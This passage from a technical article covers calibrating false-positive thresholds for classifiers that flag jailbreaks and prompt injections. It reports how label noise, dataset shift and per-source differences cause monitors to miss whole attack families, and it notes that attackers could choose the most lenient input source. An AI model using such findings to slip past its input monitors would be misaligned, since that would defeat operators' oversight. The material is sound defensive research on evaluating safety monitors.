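The ranked-score rule also assumes that every negative is benign. Suppose 10 of 1,000 supposed negatives (1%) are mislabelled attacks, typical of harmful inputs. Suppose also that the classifier scores every attack above every benign prompt, so a perfect threshold exists. The ten highest scores then belong to the attacks. For a 1% target at 95% confidence, the rule sets the threshold at the fifth-highest score. The true FPR at that threshold is zero, but on average 55% of harmful inputs score too low to be flagged.

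With correct labels, the threshold would be the fifth-highest benign score and the classifier would catch every attack. The problem is worse in small samples. With close to the minimum of 299 negatives, about three would be mislabeled attacks, and a threshold at the highest score would miss 75% of harmful inputs on average.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove a general result for the conformal rule, which limits the average FPR. If n₀ negatives are genuine and n₁ are mislabelled, the average FPR is at most

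α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) · (1 − α − F),

where F is the average share of mislabelled examples that score at or below the threshold. When attacks mostly score high, F is small and the FPR falls below the target. When the classifier gives all the mislabelled attacks low scores, F is 1 and the bound rises, but only slightly. With ten attacks among 1,000 supposed negatives, it rises from 1% to 1.01%. Hidden attacks are therefore mainly a threat to detection.

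### Correcting for known label noise

Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, adapted the umbrella algorithm to wrong labels. Let g₀ be the share of supposed negatives that are truly benign, and g₁ the share of supposed attacks that are truly benign. At a threshold t, let A₀(t) and A₁(t) be the shares of supposed negatives and supposed attacks that raise an alarm. If labelling errors depend only on whether an example is benign or harmful, then A₀(t) exceeds the true FPR by

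D(t) = (1 − g₀)/(g₀ − g₁) · (A₁(t) − A₀(t)).

For example, suppose 1% of the examples labelled negative are actually attacks, all the examples labelled as attacks are correct, and a threshold flags 80% of attacks and 1.79% of the examples labelled negative. The true FPR is then 1.00%, which is 0.79 percentage points below the measured rate.

For each candidate threshold, the algorithm calculates the usual upper bound on the share of supposed negatives that are flagged, then subtracts an estimate of D. It picks the lowest threshold for which the result is within the target. It therefore needs labelled attacks as well as negatives. It splits the negatives into three parts, one each for training the classifier, setting the threshold and estimating D. If the parts are equal, a 1% target at 95% confidence requires at least 897 negatives.

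For the guarantee to hold, the operator also needs estimates of g₀ and g₁ that do not overstate the share of wrong labels. These estimates need not be exact, but an unbiased estimate is not enough, because it will often overstate that share.

Yao and colleagues showed this in a simulation with 5% wrong labels in each class and a 10% target that should be exceeded at most 10% of the time. With the correct noise level, thresholds exceeded the target in 7.8% to 10.5% of simulations. When the algorithm assumed 7% noise, the failure rate was 13.6% with 200 examples per class and 46.2% with 2,000. The failure rate rose because more data reduced the margin for sampling error but left the error in the noise level unchanged. Assuming 3% noise was safe, and with 2,000 examples per class the classifier missed 23.0% of positives, compared with 20.1% at the correct noise level and 26.8% with no correction.

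The method also worked on a set of 4,601 emails in which Yao and colleagues changed labels so that 5% of each class was wrong. Across four types of classifier, the corrected thresholds missed the target in at most 9.6% of splits. They let through 12.0% to 22.6% of spam, compared with 15.2% to 31.4% for uncorrected thresholds. However, the researchers changed labels at random within each class, as the method assumes, whereas human labellers are more likely to miss an attack that looks harmless.

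When the target FPR is low, a small error in the estimated share of attacks among the supposed negatives can greatly change the corrected FPR. If the operator in the worked example believed that 1.5% of the supposed negatives were attacks, the correction would give an FPR of 0.60% when the true value was 1.00%. If a random check of 300 supposed negatives found three attacks, the operator could conclude with 95% confidence only that at least 0.27% were attacks. Correcting with that lower bound would remove about 0.2 percentage points of the 0.79-point excess in the measured FPR.

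### Reviewing the highest-scoring negatives

An operator can also look for the mislabelled attacks directly. They cause problems by scoring high, so the approach that takes the least work is to have people review the highest-scoring negatives and remove any that are harmful. Bashari and colleagues tested this on six image datasets with a 1% target, using 50 reviews and averaging over 100 random splits.

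| Share of supposed negatives mislabelled | FPR with no cleaning | FPR after deleting top scores unreviewed | FPR after reviewing top scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% |

With 5% mislabelled, reviewing raised the detection rate to 1.79 times its level without cleaning, close to the 1.96 times that perfect labels would have given. Reviewing a random sample of 50 instead and calibrating only on the confirmed negatives was useless at this target, because the conformal rule needs at least 99 negatives.

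Deleting the top scores without review sets the threshold too low, because some of those scores belong to genuine negatives, which determine the threshold. If all 1,000 negatives were genuine and an operator deleted the top ten, the conformal rule for a 1% target would set the threshold at what had been the 19th-highest score, and the expected FPR would be 1.9%.

Reviewing avoids most of this bias, but the guarantee that Bashari and colleagues prove requires the number of reviews to be at most α(n + 1). With a 1% target, that allows ten reviews for 1,000 negatives and only one for 100. The guarantee limits the average FPR to the target plus a small allowance of 1/(n₀ + 1), but does not provide 95% confidence for a particular threshold. In one of their experiments, the FPR stayed within the target even with more reviews than the condition allows.

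The proof also assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. With 1,000 negatives and the ranked-score rule, wrongly removing one genuine negative from above the threshold moves the threshold from the fifth-highest score to the sixth-highest. The chance that the false-positive rate exceeds a 1% target then rises from about 3% to about 7%, more than the permitted 5%. Reviewers may be especially likely to make this mistake with an ambiguous prompt if they know the classifier gave it a high score, so the operator should hide the scores and mix in some lower-scoring examples.

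Reviewing only the examples labelled as negatives introduces a further bias, because it can remove high-scoring examples from the calibration set but never add any. If someone labelled a harmless question about phishing as an attack, it is missing from the set, although similar questions will raise false alarms in use. To find such cases, the operator also has to review the examples labelled as attacks, particularly those that score near the threshold.

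## Experiments that apply a threshold to a different dataset

Independent units and correct labels make a calibration set good evidence about its own source, but they don't help much if the classifier receives inputs from somewhere else. Researchers measure the size of this problem by setting a threshold on one dataset and counting the false positives on another.

### From curated instructions to real users

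Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that use a language model's internal signals. MTK, described earlier, compares each prompt with stored benign and malicious prompts. GradSafe makes a similar comparison using gradients, which describe how training on the prompt would change the model's weights. HiddenDetect checks the model's hidden states for signs of refusal. The fourth detector is a linear probe trained on 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. Their baseline was windowed perplexity, which measures how improbable a stretch of text is under a language model. They ran all five methods on four open chat models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna), for a total of 20 detector–model pairs.

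Each threshold was set for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then tested for false alarms on 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat, which both collect what real users typed to chatbots. With Llama-2, MTK's FPR stayed close to 5% on new Dolly prompts but was 23.6% on ToxicChat. Its FPR on ToxicChat was 11.6% with Llama-3, 25.2% with Vicuna and 27.2% with Mistral.

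The other detectors had the same problem. On each of the two real-user datasets, 19 of the 20 detector-model pairs exceeded the 5% false-positive target. The exception in both cases was HiddenDetect on Mistral, which caught only 3.7% of attacks.

Some of these misses could be due to chance, since 200 prompts leave a lot of sampling error. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that if Dolly and ToxicChat prompts were interchangeable, the realised FPR would exceed about 9% only 5% of the time. On ToxicChat, it exceeded 9% for 16 of the 20 pairs.

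To separate the effect of the calibration set's size from that of its source, the researchers calibrated MTK on subsets of ToxicChat as small as the Dolly set. The resulting FPR was lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the number of prompts cannot explain the gap. They ran this control only for MTK and do not report the rates. For the other detectors, the direction of the errors also suggests that sample size was not the cause. A small sample from the right population should give a threshold that is too high about as often as one that is too low, but nearly all of these thresholds were too low.

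The thresholds were too low because Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' prompts. For MTK and the linear probe, this may be partly because 300 of the 800 benign prompts they use for reference or training also come from Dolly (though not the same ones used for calibration). But GradSafe and windowed perplexity don't use Dolly prompts this way, and they also exceeded the target false-positive rate on all four models. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak barely changed the results. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, but they still didn't meet the target exactly.

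### What recalibration cost

Tehabsim and colleagues then reset the thresholds using about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts. On other ToxicChat prompts, the realised FPRs returned to about 5%, and the highest of the 20 was 7.2%. The table gives the results for Llama-2, with detection averaged over twelve attack families.

| Detector | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | FPR on WildChat, Dolly threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | FPR on ToxicChat, ToxicChat threshold | Detection, ToxicChat threshold |
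|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 20.0% | 96.5% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 9.6% | 77.5% | 4.4% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 10.0% | 62.0% | 4.4% | 48.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 15.6% | 34.3% | 6.0% | 25.2% |

MTK's detection rate fell by almost 40 percentage points from 96.5%, a rate it had never achieved at a 5% FPR on real users' prompts. An operator who took the FPR from Dolly and the detection rate from the attack datasets would have overestimated MTK's performance. Among the internal detectors, GradSafe on Mistral had the largest proportional loss, with detection falling from 75.4% to 35.0%. Its Dolly threshold had flagged 30.4% of ToxicChat.

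The averages hide much larger differences between attack families. At the recalibrated threshold, 11 of the 16 pairs of internal detector and model caught fewer than 20% of attacks in at least one family of 50 or more prompts, even though the AUROC for that family was at least 0.85.

In the case mentioned earlier, MTK on Llama-2 caught 11.4% of one family at a realised FPR of 5.4% and all of it at 7.6%. On 500 test prompts, those rates correspond to 27 and 38 false alarms. The other 88.6% of the family scored in the narrow band between the two thresholds. If both classes had normally distributed scores with equal spread, the same AUROC of 0.942 would imply about 73% detection at the lower FPR.

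With 1,000 calibration prompts, the standard error of the true FPR near 5% is about 0.7 percentage points, so a threshold would rarely move by the full 2.2 points by chance. With 200 prompts, it is about 1.5 points, and the choice of calibration prompts could well determine whether the detector catches this family. On Llama-3, by contrast, MTK caught only 0.2% of the same family, which Tehabsim and colleagues treat as a stable miss.

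The threshold also depends on the reference data stored in the detector. When the researchers redrew MTK's stored prompts, kept the test prompts fixed and recalibrated each time, detection of this family on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. The settings released with MTK ranked first or second by average AUROC among 50 random seeds on every model, so MTK's results above may be better than a typical draw would give. An operator who changes a detector's reference data needs to recalibrate it and recheck its detection rate.

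### Could sampling error explain the miss?

Gao's test on AgentDojo also missed its target FPR, although the calibration and test sets came from the same benchmark. The calibration set had 100 negative cases, and for a 10% target the ranked-score rule set the threshold at the fifth-highest score, with a 95% upper bound of 8.9% on the true FPR. On the test set, the monitor that used only the agent's internal activations flagged 14 of 75 negatives, or 18.7%. Both sets used the same agent, the same attack and the highest score over ten attempts, but different user tasks.

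A miss like this can arise by chance in two places. The calibration draw may have produced a threshold that is too low, and the test set may contain unusually many high-scoring negatives. A good check has to allow for both. If all the negatives are independent draws from one population, the true FPR of the threshold follows the Beta distribution from the ranked-score rule, and the number of test alarms is binomial given that FPR. Averaging the binomial over the Beta gives the beta-binomial distribution. For a threshold at the r-th highest of n calibration scores, the probability of k alarms among m test negatives is

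P(K = k) = C(m, k) · B(k + r, m − k + n − r + 1) / B(r, n − r + 1),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of m items and B is the beta function. The expected number of alarms is mr/(n + 1), which is 3.7 for Gao's threshold. The probability of 14 or more is 0.0017, so sampling error is a poor explanation.

The operator can also find this probability by counting. They rank all 175 scores, 100 from calibration and 75 from the test set, from highest to lowest. At least 14 test scores lie above the fifth-highest calibration score exactly when the top 18 scores include at most four from calibration. If the two sets come from the same population, every ordering is equally likely, so we expect about ten of the top 18 to come from calibration. The hypergeometric distribution, which most spreadsheets include, gives the chance of four or fewer. For any other study, the chance that at least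 k test scores lie above the r-th highest calibration score is the chance that the top k + r − 1 scores include at most r − 1 from calibration.

We can apply this calculation to the Dolly thresholds by treating each as the 11th-highest of 200 scores. On ToxicChat, MTK's smallest miss was 58 false alarms in 500, and sampling error alone would produce at least that many about 0.4% of the time. GradSafe and HiddenDetect each had 39 false alarms in 500 on Llama-2, and sampling error alone would produce at least that many about 12% of the time. Sampling error could easily explain those two misses, but it is unlikely to explain MTK's.

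With a small test set, the check can miss a serious shift. Gao's threshold had an expected FPR of 5%, but the probability would have fallen below 5% only with at least nine false alarms in 75, a rate of 12%. An operator who checks many thresholds should also expect a few low probabilities by chance.

The calculation assumes independent cases, which is doubtful because AgentDojo pairs user tasks with injected instructions, so several cases can share a task. The same monitor flagged none of the 75 test negatives at the stricter threshold for a 5% target, which was the second-highest calibration score. All 14 false alarms therefore had scores between the second-highest and fifth-highest calibration scores. Scores might cluster like this if related cases resemble each other, and the real probability would then be larger than 0.0017.

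The threshold probably does not meet its target on tasks like those in the test set, because the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for its FPR there is 10.6% to 29.3%. That interval also assumes independence. The check cannot show what differed between the two sets of tasks.

### Leaving out whole datasets

The experiments above applied a finished classifier to new data. Researchers can also ask how a classifier would treat a dataset if its developers had never seen it. For *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled 18 public datasets with 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious, and trained linear probes on models' internal activations to distinguish malicious prompts from benign ones.

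A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary five-fold cross-validation, where the test prompts come from the same datasets as the training prompts. In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, the researcher trains on every dataset except one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. The AUROC over the pooled held-out predictions was 0.912. For three other models, from the Gemma and Qwen families, the drop between the two evaluations was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

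Five of the datasets contain only benign prompts, so their error rates are false-positive rates. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, which Fomin did not choose to meet an FPR target, the probes gave these results on datasets they had not seen:

| Held-out benign dataset | FPR |
|---|---|
| Dolly | 0.4% |
| OpenOrca | 2.0% |
| SoftAge | 4.9% |
| 10k Prompts | 7.6% |
| Enron emails | 17.4% |

When the probe has trained on other Enron emails, its FPR on Enron's official test split is 0.8%. An operator who relied on that figure would expect about one false alarm in 125 emails, but the probe that had not trained on Enron emails flagged one in six.

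Fomin's proposed explanation is that the probes partly learn to recognise datasets. Six of the datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely benign, so for these, anything that identifies the dataset, such as the layout of an Enron email, also identifies the label. A separate classifier identified which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from with 89.1% accuracy using the activations, or 96.6% using sparse features extracted from them. Always guessing one dataset would give about 5.6% if the datasets were of equal size.

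This is good evidence that the probes could use dataset identity, but weaker evidence that doing so caused the drop. When Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, AUROC changed by only 0.1 percentage points, and he does not claim that such features cause the gap. Removing the directions in the activations that best identify datasets lowered accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference. The signals for dataset and harm therefore seem to overlap, which would make it hard to remove one and keep the other. None of seven standard remedies, including reweighting the datasets and training the probe against a dataset classifier, raised accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

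### Lost ranking and shifted scores

An operator cannot tell from a fall in pooled AUROC whether a new threshold would help. Suppose harmless prompts in the old data score between 0.1 and 0.4, harmful ones score between 0.6 and 0.8, and the threshold is 0.5. If a score shift makes every score in the new data 0.2 higher, some harmless prompts will raise alarms, but moving the threshold to 0.7 restores perfect separation. If harmful prompts in the new data instead score between 0.1 and 0.4, just like the harmless ones, the classifier no longer ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. The operator can still choose a threshold with any FPR, but it will catch no more attacks than random alarms would.

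David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, provide evidence that probes can become worse at ranking malicious prompts above benign ones on a new dataset. They trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B with 29 datasets. In cross-validation, a probe caught 97.4% of malicious prompts at a 1% FPR. They then held out each dataset in turn. For the seven datasets that contain both classes, they reset the threshold to give a 1% FPR on the held-out data, and the probes caught an average of 38.9% of malicious prompts. Further recalibration could not recover the difference because each threshold had already been adjusted to the new data.

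| Held-out dataset | Detection at 1% FPR, threshold reset |
|---|---|
| SafeGuard | 93.5% |
| Jailbreak Classification | 82.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 44.8% |
| Deepset | 34.0% |
| Qualifire | 14.4% |
| BIPIA | 2.4% |
| AgentDojo | 0.5% |

The bottom row is weak evidence because about 99% of the 5,000 AgentDojo examples are malicious. The roughly 50 negatives are too few to locate the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. Without AgentDojo, the average is 45%, so the conclusion still holds.

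The same study also found large score shifts on some datasets. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the held-out linear probe flagged 99.6% of APIGen-MT, a benign dataset of conversations in which a model uses tools, and 92.7% of xLAM, another benign tool-use dataset. It flagged only 0.1% of a set of programming exercises. All five probe designs, including the more elaborate ones, flagged at least 97% of APIGen-MT, but the two that can give some words more weight than others flagged under 1% of xLAM.

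Raising the threshold would lower the FPR on APIGen-MT, but the dataset contains no attacks, so we can't use it to measure the effect on detection or whether the classifier ranks attacks above benign conversations. Malicious tool-use conversations might score higher than the benign ones, in which case recalibration would work well, or they might score about the same. An operator with only benign examples from a new source would likewise need some harmful examples from that source to measure detection.

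Where a dataset has both classes, comparing two versions of the AUROC helps to separate the problems. A shift that affects all of a dataset's scores equally doesn't change the average of the AUROCs calculated within each dataset, but it can change the AUROC calculated from all the predictions pooled together. For a probe that uses attention to weight the words in a prompt, David and colleagues report an average within-dataset AUROC of 0.918 but a pooled AUROC of 0.810. They conclude that scores from different held-out tests are not on a common scale. Part of the difference may be due to dataset size, because pooling gives large datasets more weight. Fomin's 0.912 is also a pooled figure, so it can reflect both kinds of failure.

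The results also depend on the other training data. Both studies held out OpenOrca and used the same model, layer and fixed threshold, but the FPR was 2.0% in Fomin's study and 39.1% for the linear probe in the later one. The studies trained on different mixtures of datasets and with different settings. A single held-out result is therefore a poor predictor of the FPR of another version of the probe on the same source.

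A classifier's ranking of prompts can get worse even without a new dataset. David and colleagues added ordinary typing errors, about three character changes per prompt, to test data from familiar datasets. The AUROC fell by only 0.55 percentage points, but detection at a 1% FPR fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, and resetting the threshold could not fully restore it. The errors mostly lowered the scores of malicious prompts near the threshold.

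Improving the ranking requires changing the classifier or its input. One option is to append a fixed suffix to the user's message, apply the probe there, and remove the suffix before the model answers. Retraining the linear probe for use after such a suffix raised average detection on the seven held-out datasets from 38.9% to 47.2% at a 1% FPR.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested different wordings of the added text on attacks from nine held-out datasets and one shared pool of benign prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, a suffix asking the model to classify the input as malicious or benign raised average AUROC by 3.8 percentage points and average detection at a 1% FPR from 30.9% to 50.5%. A suffix asking it to classify the input into meaningless categories A and B raised AUROC by 3.6 points but lowered detection at a 1% FPR by 8.4 points.

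David and Fomin describe the AUROC gain as better ranking, not recalibration. They caution that the absolute rates are less reliable than the comparisons between suffixes because of offsets between the separately trained probes. The improvement was also uneven, and on a Qwen model the malicious-or-benign suffix raised detection at a 1% FPR by only 4.5 points.

The three leave-one-dataset-out studies should not count as independent confirmations, because they all come from the security company Zenity, share an author, and overlap in many of their datasets. Tehabsim and colleagues provide separate support for the distinction. Recalibrating their detectors brought the FPR back close to the target but left some attack families almost undetected.

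### Public datasets and their labels

None of these experiments tested a threshold on the private traffic of a working product. ToxicChat and WildChat contain real users' prompts, but they come from general-purpose chatbots and are probably more like each other than like the traffic of a bank's support assistant. A threshold that transfers between them might still fail on the bank's traffic. Fomin notes that testing on a held-out dataset can understate the problem when the remaining datasets were built in a similar way. If the held-out dataset is unlike anything the product will receive, the test can either overstate or understate the problem.

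The benign labels can also be wrong, particularly the automatic labels that Tehabsim and colleagues used for WildChat, but such errors are unlikely to explain the largest misses. On Llama-2, MTK flagged 20.0% of the WildChat prompts labeled benign. For its true FPR to be 5%, about 16% of those prompts would have to be attacks, and MTK would have to flag all of them.

At lower targets, far fewer bad labels would be enough to distort the measured FPR. If 1% of the test prompts labelled benign are actually attacks and the classifier catches nearly all of them, a threshold with a true FPR of 1% will appear to have an FPR of almost 2%. If the ToxicChat calibration prompts also included attacks labelled benign, those labels caused part of the recalibrated detectors' loss in detection, and correcting them would restore that part.

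## Calibrating by source

A threshold can fail on a source that was in the calibration set all along, because a pooled false-positive rate is an average over sources. Suppose 90% of a service's harmless requests come from ordinary chat, where the FPR is 1%, and 10% come from a tool for security engineers, where it is 41%. The pooled FPR is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%,

so the threshold meets a 5% target. Out of a million harmless requests a day, the classifier flags 50,000, and 41,000 of those come from the security engineers. In general, if a source supplies a share w of the negatives, a pooled FPR of α allows an FPR of up to α/w within that source.

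Something similar may have happened in Gao's test on AgentDojo, which divides its tasks into suites built around different tools, such as the messaging program Slack. At the threshold for a 5% target, the text monitor raised false alarms on two of 75 negative cases, or 2.7% (exact 95% interval 0.3% to 9.3%). Both were in the Slack suite, where the rate was 14.3%, which implies that the suite had 14 negative cases (exact 95% interval for the rate 1.8% to 42.8%).

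Two false alarms are weak evidence that a source has a high false-positive rate. If they had fallen on cases at random, the chance of both being in Slack would be 3%. But Slack was singled out only after the test, and the chance of both falling in the same suite, whichever it is, is at least 24% with four suites. Every attack the monitor caught at this threshold was also in Slack, which further suggests that scores run higher there. Gao considers the suites too small to support a guarantee for any one of them, and 14 negatives indeed cannot support a target below 19.3% at 95% confidence. Still, the pooled 2.7% is a poor estimate of the false-positive rate a Slack user would see.

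### Pooled thresholds

Under the simplest rule, the operator ignores the sources, ranks all the negatives together and applies the ranked-score rule. The FPR is then within the target, with the stated confidence, for a population with the same mix of sources as the calibration set. If the mix changes, the guarantee no longer holds. In the example above, if the security engineers grew from 10% to 20% of requests, the pooled FPR would rise from 5% to 9% with no change in the classifier or in either group's behaviour.

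Operators often collect a fixed number of prompts from each source instead of sampling from the mix. When the threshold is the highest score collected, this doesn't weaken the bound on the false-positive rate, as long as the numbers match the mix. Suppose five sources make up equal parts of the mix and an operator draws 20 prompts at random from each. Consider a score that a share α of the pooled population exceeds, and let pₖ be the share of source k that exceeds it, so the average of the pₖ is α. The chance that none of the 100 prompts exceeds this score is the product of the five terms (1 − pₖ)^20. A geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean, so this product is at most (1 − α)^100, the same bound as for 100 random draws from the mix.

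A second version of the pooled rule gives every source the same total weight. With K sources, each of the nₖ negatives in source k has a weight of 1/(K·nₖ), and the operator picks the lowest threshold at which the negatives above it have a total weight of at most α. This aims at the plain average of the sources' FPRs instead of the average over requests. Shahid (2026), in *When Average Calibration Fails*, gives the difference between the two averages. In terms of false positives, it is

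pooled FPR − equal-source FPR = Cov(nₖ, FPRₖ) / n̄,

where n̄ is the average number of negatives per source. The two agree when a source's size has nothing to do with its FPR. With 900 negatives from ordinary chat and 100 from the security engineers, the pooled FPR is 5% and the equal-source FPR is 21%, so equal weighting would force the threshold up.

Equal weighting protects small sources better, but it still limits only the average FPR across sources, with no guarantee for any particular one. If the sources contribute different numbers of negatives, the weighted threshold also loses the exact guarantee, because its FPR no longer follows the Beta distribution of a single rank. The threshold can also be erratic when a source is small. If one of five sources has only ten negatives, each carries 2% of the total weight, so for a 1% target the threshold can't be lower than the highest of those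 ten scores.

### A threshold for each source

The operator can instead apply the ranked-score rule to each source's negatives separately, a method known in the conformal prediction literature as Mondrian calibration. The system then classifies each input using the threshold for its source. Each source meets the target with the stated confidence, whatever the mix of traffic.

The system must be able to identify the source of every input at run time. This is easy if the sources are different products, but harder if they are topics or types of user that another classifier would have to predict. If users can choose which source their request appears to come from, an attacker can choose the one with the highest threshold.

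The guarantee covers one source at a time. Suppose each of five sources has a threshold that meets the target with 95% confidence. Their calibration sets are independent, so the chance that all five meet the target may be as low as 0.95^5, or 77%. To claim with 95% confidence that all five do, the operator can divide δ by five and require 99% confidence in each. For a 1% target, this raises the minimum from 299 negatives per source to 459, or from 1,495 to 2,295 in total.

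Sources with few negatives are the main difficulty. Aldirawi and Guo (2026), in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, apply the average guarantee of conformal methods to each group separately, so every source needs at least 99 negatives for a 1% target. They also prove that no fixed rule can do better if it uses only that source's data and must work for every exchangeable distribution.

To prove this limit, suppose a rule sets a finite threshold t after seeing m low-scoring negatives. If we shuffle these with one negative that scores above t and treat the last as the new input, the high-scoring one comes last with probability 1/(m + 1). The rule has then seen only the low scores, so it sets the threshold at t and raises a false alarm. Its average FPR is therefore at least 1/(m + 1), which breaks the guarantee if m + 1 is less than 1/α. With 20 prompts from a source, the lowest average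 FPR a rule can guarantee is 4.8%. Aldirawi and Guo point out that this limit does not apply to methods that borrow data from other sources, although such methods need some assumption about how the sources resemble each other.

### One threshold that holds for every source

If the system can't tell sources apart at run time, the operator can calculate a threshold for each source and apply the highest one to all of them. This limits the false-positive rate for all sources at once, without a correction for the number of sources.

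Each source k has a lowest threshold, tₖ, at which its true FPR is within the target. The hardest source is the one with the largest tₖ. The operator doesn't know which source this is, but it depends only on the populations, not on which negatives were sampled. Raising a threshold never raises an FPR, so a shared threshold T meets the target in every source exactly when T is at least the hardest source's tₖ.

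Let Tₖ be the threshold that the ranked-score rule calculates from the sample for source k, and let the shared threshold be the maximum of the Tₖ. The shared threshold is at least as high as the one calculated for the hardest source, so it can be too low only if that one is too low, which happens with probability at most δ. Errors in the other sources' thresholds don't raise this probability, because a low one can't pull the maximum below the hardest source's threshold, and a high one can only make the shared threshold stricter.

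When each source has its own threshold, a source whose threshold is too low still uses it, so all K calculations have to succeed. If each calculation fails with probability at most δ, the probability that at least one fails can be as high as Kδ, so a claim about all the sources together needs a smaller δ for each.

Aldirawi and Guo prove that using the highest of the groups' thresholds keeps each group's average error within its own target, even if groups overlap. An operator could therefore define sources by product and also by language, and count a Spanish request to a coding tool under both Spanish and the coding tool.

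For the operator with 20 prompts from each of five sources, the shared threshold is the highest of all 100 scores, 0.97. Two bounds on its FPR each hold at 95% confidence. The FPR is at most 2.95% for the pooled population, and at most 13.9% for every source, which is the bound that 20 prompts support. If the five sources were alike, the 2.95% bound would apply to each of them. But if one source always produced the highest scores, its own 20 prompts would set the threshold, and the other 80 would not tighten its bound. If the operator had instead set a separate threshold at each source's highest score, the bound would be 13.9% for any one source but 20.6% for all five at once.

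An operator needs 299 prompts from each of the five sources, or 1,495 in total, to show that every source has an FPR below 1%. Showing that every source is below 5% takes 59 from each, or 295 in total. That total is close to the 299 prompts needed to show a pooled FPR below 1%, because if the pooled rate over five equal sources is 1%, no single source can be above 5%.

If any source has too few negatives to support the target, its threshold is infinite. The shared maximum is then infinite too, so the operator must abstain on every source.

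### Shrinking towards the pool

A compromise is to pull each source's threshold part of the way towards the pooled one:

shrunk threshold = wₖ · (source's threshold) + (1 − wₖ) · (pooled threshold), with wₖ = nₖ/(nₖ + n₀).

The more negatives a source has, the closer its shrunk threshold is to the threshold set from its data alone. A larger constant n₀ pulls the shrunk threshold more strongly toward the pooled one. If n₀ is 50, the source's own threshold has a weight of 0.29 for a source with 20 prompts. If that threshold is the source's highest score, 0.97, and the pooled threshold is 0.91, the shrunk threshold is 0.93, which flags at least one of the 20 prompts.

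Shrinking often improves estimates on average across many groups, but it gives no guarantee for any one of them. It lowers the threshold for the sources that seem to need a higher one. An infinite threshold also can't be averaged with a finite one. Shahid avoids this by shrinking the estimated error rate at each candidate threshold, instead of the thresholds themselves, and adding a margin for sample size. For false positives, a source with 20 negatives in a pool of 100 would have a margin of 2.9% at Shahid's preferred n₀ of 19, which already exceeds a 1% target, so the source would still have no threshold.

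The table compares the rules for five sources of equal weight, a 1% target and 95% confidence.

| Rule | Needs the source at run time | What it guarantees | Fewest negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | No | FPR averaged over the calibration mix | 299 in total |
| Pooled with equal source weights | No | Nothing exact when source sizes differ | None defined |
| Separate thresholds, one claim per source | Yes | Each source taken alone | 299 per source |
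| Separate thresholds, one claim for all | Yes | All sources together | 459 per source |
| Shared maximum | No | All sources together | 299 per source |
| Shrunk thresholds | Yes | Nothing exact | None defined |

### A trial with twenty hospitals

The fullest comparison of these rules comes from medicine. Shahid used 1,251 brain scans from the FeTS-2022 collection, kept the 20 hospitals with at least six patients, and split each hospital's patients evenly between calibration and testing, using three different random splits. A ready-made model marked the region of each scan that might be tumour. The error to limit was the share of the tumour left outside this region, with a target of 10%. This is a false-negative rate, but limiting it involves the same kind of trade-off as limiting false positives, because a more cautious threshold always lowers the error but has a drawback. Here the marked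 region gets larger, so the table gives its size as a multiple of the true tumour's.

| Rule | Hospitals above 10%, out of 20 | Error at the worst hospital | Size of marked region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 8.0 | 17.8% | 1.5× |
| Separate thresholds | 1.3 | 11.1% | 83.2× |
| Average of hospital thresholds, weighted by size | 8.3 | 18.6% | 1.4× |
| Average of hospital thresholds, equal weights | 1.7 | 11.3% | 2.3× |
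| Shrunk, n₀ = 9 | 1.3 | 11.2% | 28.8× |
| Shrunk, n₀ = 19 | 2.7 | 12.5% | 2.0× |
| Highest of the pooled and shrunk thresholds (n₀ = 9), used at every hospital | 0 | 5.0% | 67.3× |

The pooled threshold worked on average but failed at eight hospitals. One of the largest hospitals, which supplied 30% of the patients, was among them with an error of 15.0%, so small samples can't fully explain the failures. Separate thresholds mostly fixed the errors but made the output useless at many hospitals. With five calibration patients, the margin for sample size alone is 1/6, or 16.7%, which exceeds the 10% target, so the method has to mark nearly everything. Shahid did not test the maximum of the separate thresholds, but did test a similar method that applies the highest of the pooled and shrunk thresholds to every hospital. It met the target everywhere, but the marked regions averaged 67 times the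 size of the tumour.

Averaging the hospitals' thresholds with equal weights may not work as well for alarms as it appears to in the table. It worked for the hospitals because the small ones defaulted to the most cautious threshold, which raised the average. An alarm threshold has no natural maximum unless the score is a probability. If the most cautious threshold is infinite, the average is infinite too, and if it is 1.0, the average depends on how many small sources there are.

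When Shahid removed the margin for sample size from the shrunk thresholds, the number of failing hospitals rose to between eight and nine, about as many as with pooling. When Shahid chose the hospitals' thresholds to make the marked regions as small as possible, subject to a limit on the average error, 12.3 hospitals failed, and the worst had an error of 35.1%. The optimiser met the limit on average error while leaving high errors at a few difficult hospitals. The same can happen when an operator tunes separate thresholds for maximum detection under a single pooled FPR limit.

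The counts of failing hospitals are rough because some hospitals had only three test patients, so a valid threshold could exceed 10% there by chance. The trial used one model and one dataset, and Shahid says the shrunk thresholds have no formal guarantee.

### A trial with twelve survey groups

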